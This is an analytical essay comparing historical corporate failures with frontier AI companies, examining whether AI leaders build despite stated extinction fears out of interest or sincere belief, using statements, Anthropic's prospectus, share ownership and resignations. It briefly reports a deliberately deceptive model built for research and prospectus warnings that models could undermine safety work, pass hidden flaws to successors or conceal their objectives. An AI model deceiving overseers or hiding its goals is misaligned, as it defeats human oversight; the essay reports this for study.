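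The railway promoter George Hudson, who controlled four of Britain's largest railway companies, paid dividends to existing shareholders out of newly raised money. He also had his companies buy shares from him at inflated prices (Harford, 2025, *Are bubbles good, actually?*).

But most investors lost money because there was too little traffic, not because of the omitted costs. Odlyzko finds that if revenues had been as high as investors hoped, they would have earned good returns even at the true cost of construction. He finds no sign that promoters secretly knew traffic would be too low.

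#### Who invested, and whether they were deluded

Some historians see the railway mania as a swindle. *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003) discusses Bryer's theory that wealthy Londoners, with government help, used misleading accounts to take money from middle-class provincial investors.

Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, tested the claim that insiders swindled naive investors, using Parliament's lists of people who had subscribed to new railways. Women and clergymen, the stereotypical victims, provided only 1.2% of the capital. Merchants provided 30.7%, and about a quarter of MPs invested. Londoners, the supposed swindlers, provided 29.9%. Members of the committees that promoted new railways provided 18.5% of the capital for their own schemes and also invested in others. The railways they chose did worse than average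 in the long run. Directors of established railways chose better ones, but insiders as a whole did no better than other experienced investors.

These subscriptions resemble the mortgage managers' house purchases but are weaker evidence of belief. A subscriber paid a deposit of only 10% and could sell his certificate as soon as trading began, often at a large profit. A promoter could therefore subscribe to a railway he expected to fail. He took some risk, because original subscribers remained liable for the company's debts until Parliament approved the company, even if they had sold. The subscription lists don't show who sold in time.

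Campbell and Turner disagree with Odlyzko less than their titles suggest. Odlyzko writes that most investors were new to shares. Campbell and Turner found that at least 30.6% of Scottish subscribers already held bank shares, and that they provided 43.9% of Scottish railway capital. So most subscribers may have been beginners even though experienced investors supplied much of the money. Experienced investors can also share a mistaken belief about future traffic. Campbell and Turner leave open why so many people made such a poor investment, but one explanation they suggest is that investors were riding a bubble and hoped to sell in time.

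Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, comes closer to disagreeing directly with Odlyzko. He finds that share prices correctly predicted short-term changes in dividends but not later ones, and concludes that investors were short-sighted but rational. Odlyzko would call the same investors irrational because they did not check the long-term figures. In both accounts, investors sincerely acted on forecasts that were too high, but the accounts differ on whether investors should have known better, and therefore on whether the investments were self-damaging or merely unlucky.

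A later article by Odlyzko weakens his side of this argument. Odlyzko (2016) says that few people at the time recognised that prevailing ideas about economic growth were wrong. If so, ordinary investors are harder to blame for accepting them, although a merchant with a large sum at stake had good reason to do the arithmetic.

### Where interest and belief work in sequence

In some of these cases, one person's self-interest led to another person's sincere mistake. Nokia's middle managers hid problems to protect themselves, and top managers based their plans on what they heard. Railway promoters left out costs to attract money, and investors took the estimates seriously. An investigator would have to question both Nokia's chief executive and its middle managers to find both the honest mistake and the self-interest behind it. Changing the chief executive's pay would not have corrected the reports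 he received, but protecting people who brought bad news might have.

At NASA, the pressure came first and gradually changed what engineers believed. Once they had accepted a damaged O-ring as normal, that belief could have survived even if the pressure had stopped. At Polaroid, the belief may have come first. Managers gained influence because they believed in film, and they then had a personal reason to defend that belief.

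Five famous cases that all ended badly can't show how often any of these patterns occurs, so the last column of the table is a judgement about each case alone.

| Case | Evidence of knowledge | Private gain | Peer agreement | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns-Manville | Strong for workers' disease from the 1930s, weak for the company's later ruin | Decades of profits and secure jobs before the lawsuits | Rival manufacturers agreed to keep quiet | Vested interest, mostly at workers' expense |
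| Challenger | Thiokol engineers warned of the cold, but managers probably thought the risk was small | Keeping to the schedule and pleasing a customer, with heavy losses if the launch failed | Years of formal approval, then open disagreement on the last night | Shared belief that grew under pressure |
| Polaroid | Managers knew the technology well but misjudged what it would do to film | Status and budgets for film managers | Senior managers agreed, while the digital group did not | Shared belief, perhaps partly motivated |
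| Nokia | Middle managers knew of software problems that top managers underestimated | Middle managers protected their jobs and standing | Silence looked like agreement | Vested interest in the middle, mistaken belief at the top |
| Railway Mania | Promoters knew of missing costs, but few people foresaw the lack of traffic | Early share profits for promoters and subscribers | Wide, including experienced investors | Shared belief, which promoters exploited |

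## What the leaders of AI developers have said and written

Johns-Manville's executives knew that asbestos was harming workers and kept quiet. By contrast, several leaders of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have said publicly that the technology they are building could kill everyone, including themselves, but have continued to build it.

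The leaders of AI developers usually say that AI is dangerous, that somebody will build it anyway, and that the world is better off if their own company builds it. Many of the industry's critics share only the first of these beliefs.

Suppose a founder thinks AI carries a 20% chance of catastrophe if her company doesn't develop it. If the company does, its safety research might lower the chance to 19%, or the extra competition might raise it to 22%. Leaving aside what she would earn, she should develop AI in the first case but not in the second. The 20% doesn't affect her choice, because she faces it either way. So a leader's public statement that the risk is high is evidence that he thinks AI is dangerous, but very little evidence of why he builds it.

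The founder's choice depends on a difference of a few percentage points that nobody can measure, so self-interest can easily sway it. In the debating experiments, preparing one side of an argument moved people's factual beliefs by about 3.5 points. If careful reasoning would lead the founder to think her company adds 2 points to the danger, a shift of that size would lead her to think it removes 1.5.

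### How the statements changed over time

Two essays quote many of these statements but disagree about the people who made them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, try to explain the leaders' behaviour in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) argues that the companies' warnings are sincere. Altman's email in the table became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later brought against the company.

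| Date | Speaker and position | Statement | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind | The chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI is "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Danger |
| 2013 | Dario Amodei, not yet working in technology | Joins a long debate with AI safety advocates about strategy | Danger |
| 2015 | Sam Altman, shortly before co-founding OpenAI | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Danger |
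| 2015 | Altman, in an email to Musk | Stopping AI is almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first | Others will build it, so better us |
| 2017 | Amodei, an employee of OpenAI | Companies may race and neglect safety, but he hopes they can cooperate | Danger, but a race is avoidable |
| June 2025 | Musk, head of the AI company xAI | "it's happening whether I do it or not" | Others will build it |
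| September 2025 | Amodei, head of Anthropic | There is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Danger |
| September 2026 | Altman, head of OpenAI | Even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade is "unacceptable" | Danger |

Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei's figure covers destabilised societies and severe misuse as well as extinction. In an interview that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, he gave a 10 to 25% chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) treats the same range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a stronger claim than he made. In a remark reported in Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, Altman says what risk he finds unacceptable but not how large he thinks the risk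 is.

Amodei had no AI product to promote in 2013, so his early concern is hard to explain as advertising. Altman's 2015 warning is weaker evidence of sincere concern because he was about to start an organisation that needed money, and the warning may have helped to raise it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that around that time, talented executives could raise tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI might end the world.

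The leaders changed their minds more about whether anyone could stop AI than about how dangerous it was. Musk, who had called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", said in 2025 that he had dragged his feet until he realised it would happen without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. He did not give making AI safer as one of these reasons for joining. His reasoning is closer to a vested interest, though the gain he describes is excitement rather than money.

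In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called humanity's encounter with powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He also wrote that the belief that doom is inevitable is false and self-fulfilling. The belief that rivals will never stop can be self-fulfilling too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that would both like to stop but don't trust each other. In September 2026, Amodei returned to something like his 2017 hope when he called on AI companies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to coordinate to slow progress. It is consistent to believe that powerful AI is inevitable but that the speed of its development is not. But then its inevitability is a reason to build it eventually, not to build it as fast as a rival does.

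Yudkowsky and Soares think some of these reasons are excuses. They say that engineers at AI companies, when asked why they do this work, answer that otherwise China will do it first. Nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began. Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone who sincerely feared both outcomes would at least suggest an international treaty.

A new reason for an old decision is suspicious, but it can be sincere if circumstances have changed, and Chinese AI companies have become much stronger competitors since 2015. The complaint about treaties also applies less to Amodei, who has now asked for coordination. An adviser he hired at OpenAI in 2017 proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body.

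### Why each company thinks it should be the builder

Anthropic's researchers have a serious argument for building advanced models themselves. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described a team there trying to create a deceptive version of the company's model, Claude, to find out whether the usual training methods would remove the deception. Researchers need a fairly capable model for this experiment, so those who don't build one must rely on others for access.

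According to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, the company commented after the White House Accord of September 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Safety work is a reason to have a good model, but not necessarily the best one, since a company in second place can still study deception. It may have less influence over rivals and governments, but a company that speeds up to stay in first place also gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

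Several AI companies began because their founders did not trust the existing ones. Altman wanted an alternative to Google. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Vox reports that they wanted to build a company that put safety first. Ilya Sutskever later left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. At most one company can be right that it is the most responsible, and each new company adds a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors increase the risk of disaster. The founders may have made the same mistake as the players in the market-entry experiment, who expected many competitors but thought they would beat them.

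A new company could still reduce the danger if its rivals copied its precautions. The founder in the example would have to judge whether her own company would reduce the danger more in this way than it would increase it by adding competition.

### What private records add

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept a private journal that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit. In 2017, while OpenAI's founders were arguing about creating a for-profit company, he asked himself in the journal what would take him to $1 billion. He wasn't writing for the public, so the entry is better evidence of his motives than an interview would be. It shows that he considered his own fortune when thinking about how to organise OpenAI. It doesn't show what he thought about the danger of AI, or that he would have given up on AI without the prospect of a fortune. The founders were also arguing about how much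 control Musk should have over the company, so money wasn't Brockman's only concern.

Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, was the adviser who proposed the coalition of labs. In a *New Yorker* passage that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalls presenting the idea to OpenAI's executives as a way to avoid a catastrophic arms race. The international body would have been something like NATO. Hedley says that Brockman didn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

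If Hedley is right, Brockman showed little interest in the kind of collective restraint that Charles Prince says he asked bank regulators for. But Hedley described these conversations about nine years later, and he worked for Amodei, who became Brockman's opponent in a long internal conflict. Brockman also might have asked how to win because he wanted to be rich, or because he thought the world would be safer if his own company won.

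Jacob Coxon spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this "is not a marketing stunt". He said that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose milder words for the press.

Coxon describes leaders who sound more frightened in private than in public, as the vested-interest account predicts of people who know a risk and take it anyway. If their warnings were mainly advertising, they should sound more frightened in public. Coxon was campaigning against the companies when he wrote this, and he didn't name anyone. However, it would have been easier for him to criticise them by calling their warnings fake.

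### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. Investors can sue a company for leaving out an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of fear than the same warning in a private letter. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Even so, Anthropic's list is unusually long. It takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of Musk's SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

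The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Its stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its legal charter thus includes the belief that it should build AI. The founders will jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. The share has no claim on profits, so it gives the founders only control, which they may want for the mission, for themselves or for both.

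Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It states that people "within our organization" have raised such concerns, as have outside researchers and regulators (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*). In a letter at the front of the prospectus, the seven founders list four broad kinds of risk: loss of control, misuse, economic disruption and abuse by authoritarian governments (Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter*, 2026).

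Some readers thought these warnings were extraordinary, but Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thought they were too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he wrote that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and impersonally, treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering, and played down the danger quite a lot. If he is right, Anthropic was more cautious about discussing extinction with investors than its chief executive had been on stage, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the company talked about extinction to sell shares.

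#### The plan to let AI build AI

Mowshowitz's reading of the business plan matters more for the question of motive. He says Anthropic intends to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and claims that its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any limit on speed to apply to the whole industry.

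Anthropic also describes the dangers of this plan to investors:

- Its models already write a large share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes its warning that a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work.
- Models could pass on flaws to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News.
- New models could arrive faster than the company can evaluate them and make them safe.
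- Models have become better at hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well they follow its intentions.

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

The reason Mowshowitz finds in the filing is commercial, though Anthropic's position looks like that of the firms in the race models, which know the danger and continue because they would lose the prize if they stopped alone. Losing to rivals would be bad for Anthropic's shareholders. It would be bad for the rest of the world only if the rivals were more dangerous, so the safety argument for this plan depends entirely on the belief that Anthropic is the safer developer. If that belief is wrong, the plan serves the company's interests while increasing the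 danger to everyone.

The company also warns that the losses from one AI catastrophe could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could pay. The victims will bear whatever losses the company and its insurers can't pay, much as the lenders do in the running example.

### Whether the warnings are a sales ploy

Alexander describes three versions of the theory that AI companies warn about extinction for profit:

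1. The warnings are advertising, because an AI that could kill everyone must be clever enough for office work.
2. They distract people from present harms, such as plagiarism and water use.
3. They encourage governments to restrict AI to a few well-connected companies. Alexander thinks this version is the most popular.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, combines parts of the first two views. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself, and that it has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on the harm that current chatbots do, such as ordinary errors. The columnist Michael Hiltzik writes in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that the big AI firms have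 proposed rules that amount to self-regulation.

Alexander replies first that people outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, began campaigning on the issue in 2023. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

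This evidence makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the fear. Hinton is less of an outsider than Alexander suggests, since he had only just left Google, but he left to speak about the danger. Academics can also gain attention and research money from alarming predictions, though they have no AI model to sell.

The dates support his second reply, that the leaders were worried before they had companies, strongly for Amodei and less strongly for Altman. His third reply is that such a plot would be very stupid, and a recent episode at Anthropic supports him. Shortly before the company started presenting its shares to investors, Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), drew headlines about there being no plan. He had also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about future systems that could improve themselves.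 The State of AI points out that no bank selling the shares would want such headlines, and that companies normally spend money to suppress them.

Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that the leaders don't believe what they say about danger. It is less effective against Khlaaf's argument, because a company can exaggerate how safe it is while its leaders are privately afraid. It also doesn't settle whether companies use sincere fear to their advantage. One of Calvin's complaints is about a draft bill that Anthropic gave to Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of the states' AI laws. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. A company's interests may affect which remedy it recommends even if they don't affect how frightened its leaders are.

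### Money, power and ideology

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the cynical explanation that AI workers know the danger but do the work for personal gain. An engineer at OpenAI may think the company will destroy the world whether or not he works there. If he joins, he earns a six- or seven-figure salary, meets important people and might share in enormous power if things go well. He is like the manager with a very small *d* in the earlier model, whom almost no penalty could deter. Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation has some truth but assumes people are more calculating than they are.

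The argument that one person's choice makes no difference fits a junior engineer much better than a chief executive. If Amodei or Altman stopped building, other companies would notice, and some might slow down. Neither can consistently say that his choice makes no difference and that his company's leadership makes the world safer.

Other critics think ideology matters more than money. The journalist Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI* (2025), compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour in the name of progress. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), trace the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of overlapping philosophies whose followers hope for a vast technological future. They argue that people who warn of extinction and people who promise utopia largely agree about how important the technology is.

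An ideology can explain why someone both fears AI and builds it. In a few cases there is no conflict to explain, because a person who doesn't regard human extinction as a great loss has little reason to avoid the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of modern AI, asking whether it would be so bad if AI killed us all and succeeded us. They also quote an account of an argument in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. But Yudkowsky and Soares say most leaders don't think this way.

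There is some evidence of a common ideology inside Anthropic. Amodei leads the staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, according to *Washington Post* reporting summarized in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). A former employee told the *Post* that many colleagues believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit and so think it is "responsible" for the company to gain more power (quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*). That belief is convenient for a company trying to grow, and it could spread in the way Bénabou's model describes, from a leader to staff whose fortunes depend on him.

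However, the ideology doesn't lead everyone who holds it to build AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would be a tragedy never to build smarter-than-human AI, yet they want everyone to stop racing towards it. The ideology alone therefore can't explain why some believers founded companies and others campaigned against them.

### Habit, optimism and beliefs that people do not feel

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI researchers have become used to risks that other engineers would never accept. Bridge designers generally aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei's estimated range for the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 10,000 times as high, and AI researchers exchange estimates like his in casual conversation.

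They compare this with the history of anaesthesia. For more than two decades from the 1950s, anaesthetists accepted a death rate over a hundred times today's. They had plenty of information about safety, but they thought their record was good because they compared it with the much higher rate of surgical complications. A simple set of monitoring standards later reduced deaths.

NASA's engineers also came to accept a danger gradually, but a series of safe flights had reassured them. AI researchers have no record of surviving superhuman AI, so they can only have become used to hearing the numbers. The comparison with bridges is also limited, because a bridge designer can calculate the risk, while an AI researcher mostly guesses it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an engineer who can only guess has even more reason to worry.

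Optimists may also have been more likely to found the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some people in 2015 already thought making superhuman AI safe would be as hard as launching a rocket, and that none of those people founded OpenAI. This is the selection effect described earlier, in which the people who take a gamble are those who think its odds are best.

The available estimates only partly support the idea that founders are unusually optimistic. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, later gave even odds of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, says about 80%. Both are far above Amodei's range. But more than half of the surveyed researchers gave at least 10%, the bottom of his range, so he doesn't look optimistic compared with people who never ran an AI company. These people were also answering somewhat different questions. If founders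 are unusually optimistic, they may be optimistic about their own ability to handle the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that the leaders may not fully believe their own warnings. What people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can all differ. They quote Altman predicting, before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably destroy the world but that "great companies" would come first. They doubt that anyone really picturing his friends' deaths could talk like this.

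They admit they are guessing. The line sounds like a joke, and a cheerful manner is a poor guide to what someone expects. Surgeons and soldiers also joke about death. The theory is also hard to refute, because it can explain both a leader who sounds calm and one who sounds frightened but carries on.

Coxon's account supports the theory for some people and contradicts it for others. He says that many people at OpenAI have not deeply internalised the stakes, but that he has heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private. If those people are afraid and keep building, they must have another reason, such as money, power or the conviction that a rival would do it worse.

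## Pay, ownership and costly acts at AI developers

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Critics accuse the company's founders and staff of having a vested interest in building AI, and the listing put a public price on what they stand to gain. What some AI companies and the people in them have given up is better evidence of their beliefs, because someone who only pretends to be worried about AI has little reason to give anything up.

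### What Anthropic's founders and staff own

News outlets valued Anthropic at about $1 trillion to $2 trillion within ten days, mostly because they counted its shares differently. Some multiplied the share price by the number of existing shares, while others used a "fully diluted" count, which adds shares that could later come from options, staff awards and convertible loans. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* gives both values for the first day's close. The table applies the same two counts to the other prices, which come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

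| | Share price | Existing shares only | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| First day's close | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Close on November 23 | $87.64 | $1.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

The $2 trillion in the headline *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) is therefore the fully diluted value at a share price that didn't last the day. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports a fall from $1.76 trillion on the first day to nearer $1 trillion by November 28. If both figures used the same share count, the share price would have had to fall to about $55. More likely, only the first figure is fully diluted.

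Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings for Anthropic's seven founders that total about 1.7 billion shares, including some options and other awards. At the offer price, these are worth $141 billion, or about $20 billion per founder. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the total at nearly $150 billion and the founders' share of the company at about 10%.

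WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. The sale was 1.4% of their holdings and brought in nearly $2 billion, or about $280 million each if they sold equal amounts. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledges are not legally binding, and Canelakes notes that the prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

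A founder who already has $280 million has little personal use for more, so wanting more money to spend is a weak reason for him to risk his life. Power, status and the wish to decide how AI turns out are more plausible motives, and giving shares away hardly affects these.

Employees have a stronger financial motive. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, while a recent recruit whose shares haven't vested has much less and would lose those shares by leaving.

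About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a programme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. An employee who pledges $1 million of shares with a three-for-one match directs $4 million to charity, and if the share price doubles, the charities get another $4 million. So even an employee who wants nothing for herself has a reason to want the company to grow. Much smaller incentives shifted the debaters' beliefs in the earlier experiment, so this one could bias her judgement as an ordinary vested interest would, even though the gain isn't private.

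### Who could make Anthropic slow down

Public shareholders can't control Anthropic. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the founders decide by majority how to cast them. Any four founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders on those matters, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent people with no financial stake in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can't dismiss CEO Dario Amodei directly, but it could replace most of the directors who can. Zvi Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks like a good governance body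 but not an AI safety body.

The arrangement is meant to last. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

Kay argued that Citigroup's shareholders and directors would have removed Charles Prince if he had stopped lending. Anthropic's shareholders can't vote Amodei out, and NDTV Profit notes that the company has warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Amodei therefore can't use the same threat of removal as an excuse, and if Anthropic keeps racing, its leaders are choosing to do so.

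Anthropic's contracts with suppliers may create more pressure not to pause. A *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes puts its cloud-computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, and the company can't cancel most of them. That averages $45–64 billion a year, while Moran gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion. But the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it raised more than $100 billion in November. It could afford to pause for several months, though it might lose customers and fall behind its competitors.

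### Ownership at OpenAI

OpenAI is still private. After it restructured in October 2025, a non-profit foundation held about 26% of the company and appointed its board. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI.

If Sam Altman still owns no shares in OpenAI, he gains nothing directly from a higher share price, yet the company has competed as hard as Anthropic under him. Other OpenAI leaders may have cared more about money, as Greg Brockman's journal suggests, and Altman may want the power or standing that comes with winning. Two companies are too few to show how much share ownership matters, but a chief executive evidently doesn't need a large shareholding to join a race.

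### What share sales reveal

In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former employees sell up to $10.3 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation. They sold $6.6 billion, or 64% of the limit, and people inside OpenAI saw the shortfall as a sign of confidence, according to CNBC. Some employees may have kept their shares only to postpone tax or wait for a stock-market listing. Those who kept them did well, as Reuters put the company's value at $852 billion in March 2026. The sale suggests that many employees expected OpenAI to grow, but it doesn't show that they thought its models were safe.

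Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company reports its annual results. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most must after that sell through plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic will make many employees wait 60. An employee who sees an alarming test result on March 1 and makes a plan that day may not be able to sell until the end of April.

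The founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that they may transfer up to 29% after about six months, or sooner if the company has published its first-quarter results.

As with the bank executives, heavy selling on the permitted dates might only show that employees wanted to spread their risk. A better test would compare safety researchers with other employees who joined at the same time and own similar amounts. If the safety researchers sold more, they might have expected an accident or strict regulation. But US law requires only directors, senior officers and very large shareholders to report their sales, so outsiders can't run this test on ordinary employees.

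### Why no investment can show a fear of extinction

Even a complete record of share sales couldn't show whether someone expects AI to kill everyone. Suppose an employee has $1 million in Anthropic shares and thinks there is a 25% chance of human extinction within ten years. If humanity survives, she expects the shares to be worth $3 million, while the same money in government bonds would be worth $1.5 million. If it doesn't, both are worth nothing to her, so she keeps the shares. She would make the same choice if she put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%. thezvi makes this point about Anthropic, noting that its shares and its bonds perform identically if the company kills everyone.

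She may even hold more shares because she is frightened. If she thinks AI will soon become extremely powerful, she may expect both greater danger and, if people survive, greater profits.

The housing test worked for mortgage managers because they would live through a crash and regret having bought a house. A similar test could work for smaller AI disasters. If one of Anthropic's models caused many deaths and a government shut the company down, its shares would collapse while bonds and houses kept most of their value. An employee who thought this likely should sell. Amodei's 25% covers both smaller and larger disasters, so his shareholding could be evidence about only the part that covers smaller ones.

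A person who fears extinction has a reason to spend money now instead of saving it, but usually a weak one. A 25% chance of extinction over ten years is about 2.8% a year, which should affect her saving about as much as a 2.8-percentage-point fall in her investment returns. An 80% chance over five years is more than 27% a year, and saving for old age would then look almost pointless.

Some people do act on such a belief. Nate Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he puts nothing into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. But he campaigns against the AI race, so his choice isn't evidence of what the people running it believe. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land he could fly to. These would be useful in an epidemic or a war, but he later told *The Atlantic* that in the worst AI future "no gas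 mask is helping anyone".

How fast the newly rich give their money away may become better evidence, since a donor who expects catastrophe soon should give early. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the historian Benjamin Soskis says the sense of "extreme peril" around AI should make these donors act more urgently than earlier ones. At least one founder plans to give within weeks, but the founders haven't set a timetable for the rest of their giving. Canelakes notes that shares in donor-advised funds, a kind of charitable account, can stay there indefinitely. Many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027, however worried they are.

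### Resignations and the employee letter

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity vested, according to NDTV, so leaving cost him money. The average holding of $44 million is a poor guide to how much he lost, because early hires own much more than others. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. According to Nolan, more than 100 people there demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI.

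Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said about the danger, but not that his former managers agree with him. He left before his shares vested, which he would not have done if he had cared mainly about money. He would also have had little reason to leave if he had believed that nobody could influence the race. He has gained public attention, but he has also made himself harder to employ in the industry that pays him best.

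When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat to take the shares after journalists reported on it, and he kept them, but he couldn't have relied on that when he refused.

Anthropic's founders also took a risk when they left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. They gave up secure positions at a leading laboratory without knowing that they would become billionaires, so their later wealth doesn't show that they left for money. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders on safety, though some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. But the founders' decision to leave is poor evidence of what motivates them now that they have much more to lose.

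Resignations can make a company less cautious even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers want to stop training larger models. If half of those 30 resign in protest, only 15 of the remaining 85 want to stop, so the share falls from 30% to about 18%.

Signing a public letter, as employees did in July 2026 to call for pacing, is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Each signer risks even less if many colleagues sign or if executives say similar things. Even an employee who cares a great deal about the value of his shares can support a limit on every company at once, because it wouldn't put his own company at a disadvantage.

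### Pauses, a shelved model and a withdrawn pledge

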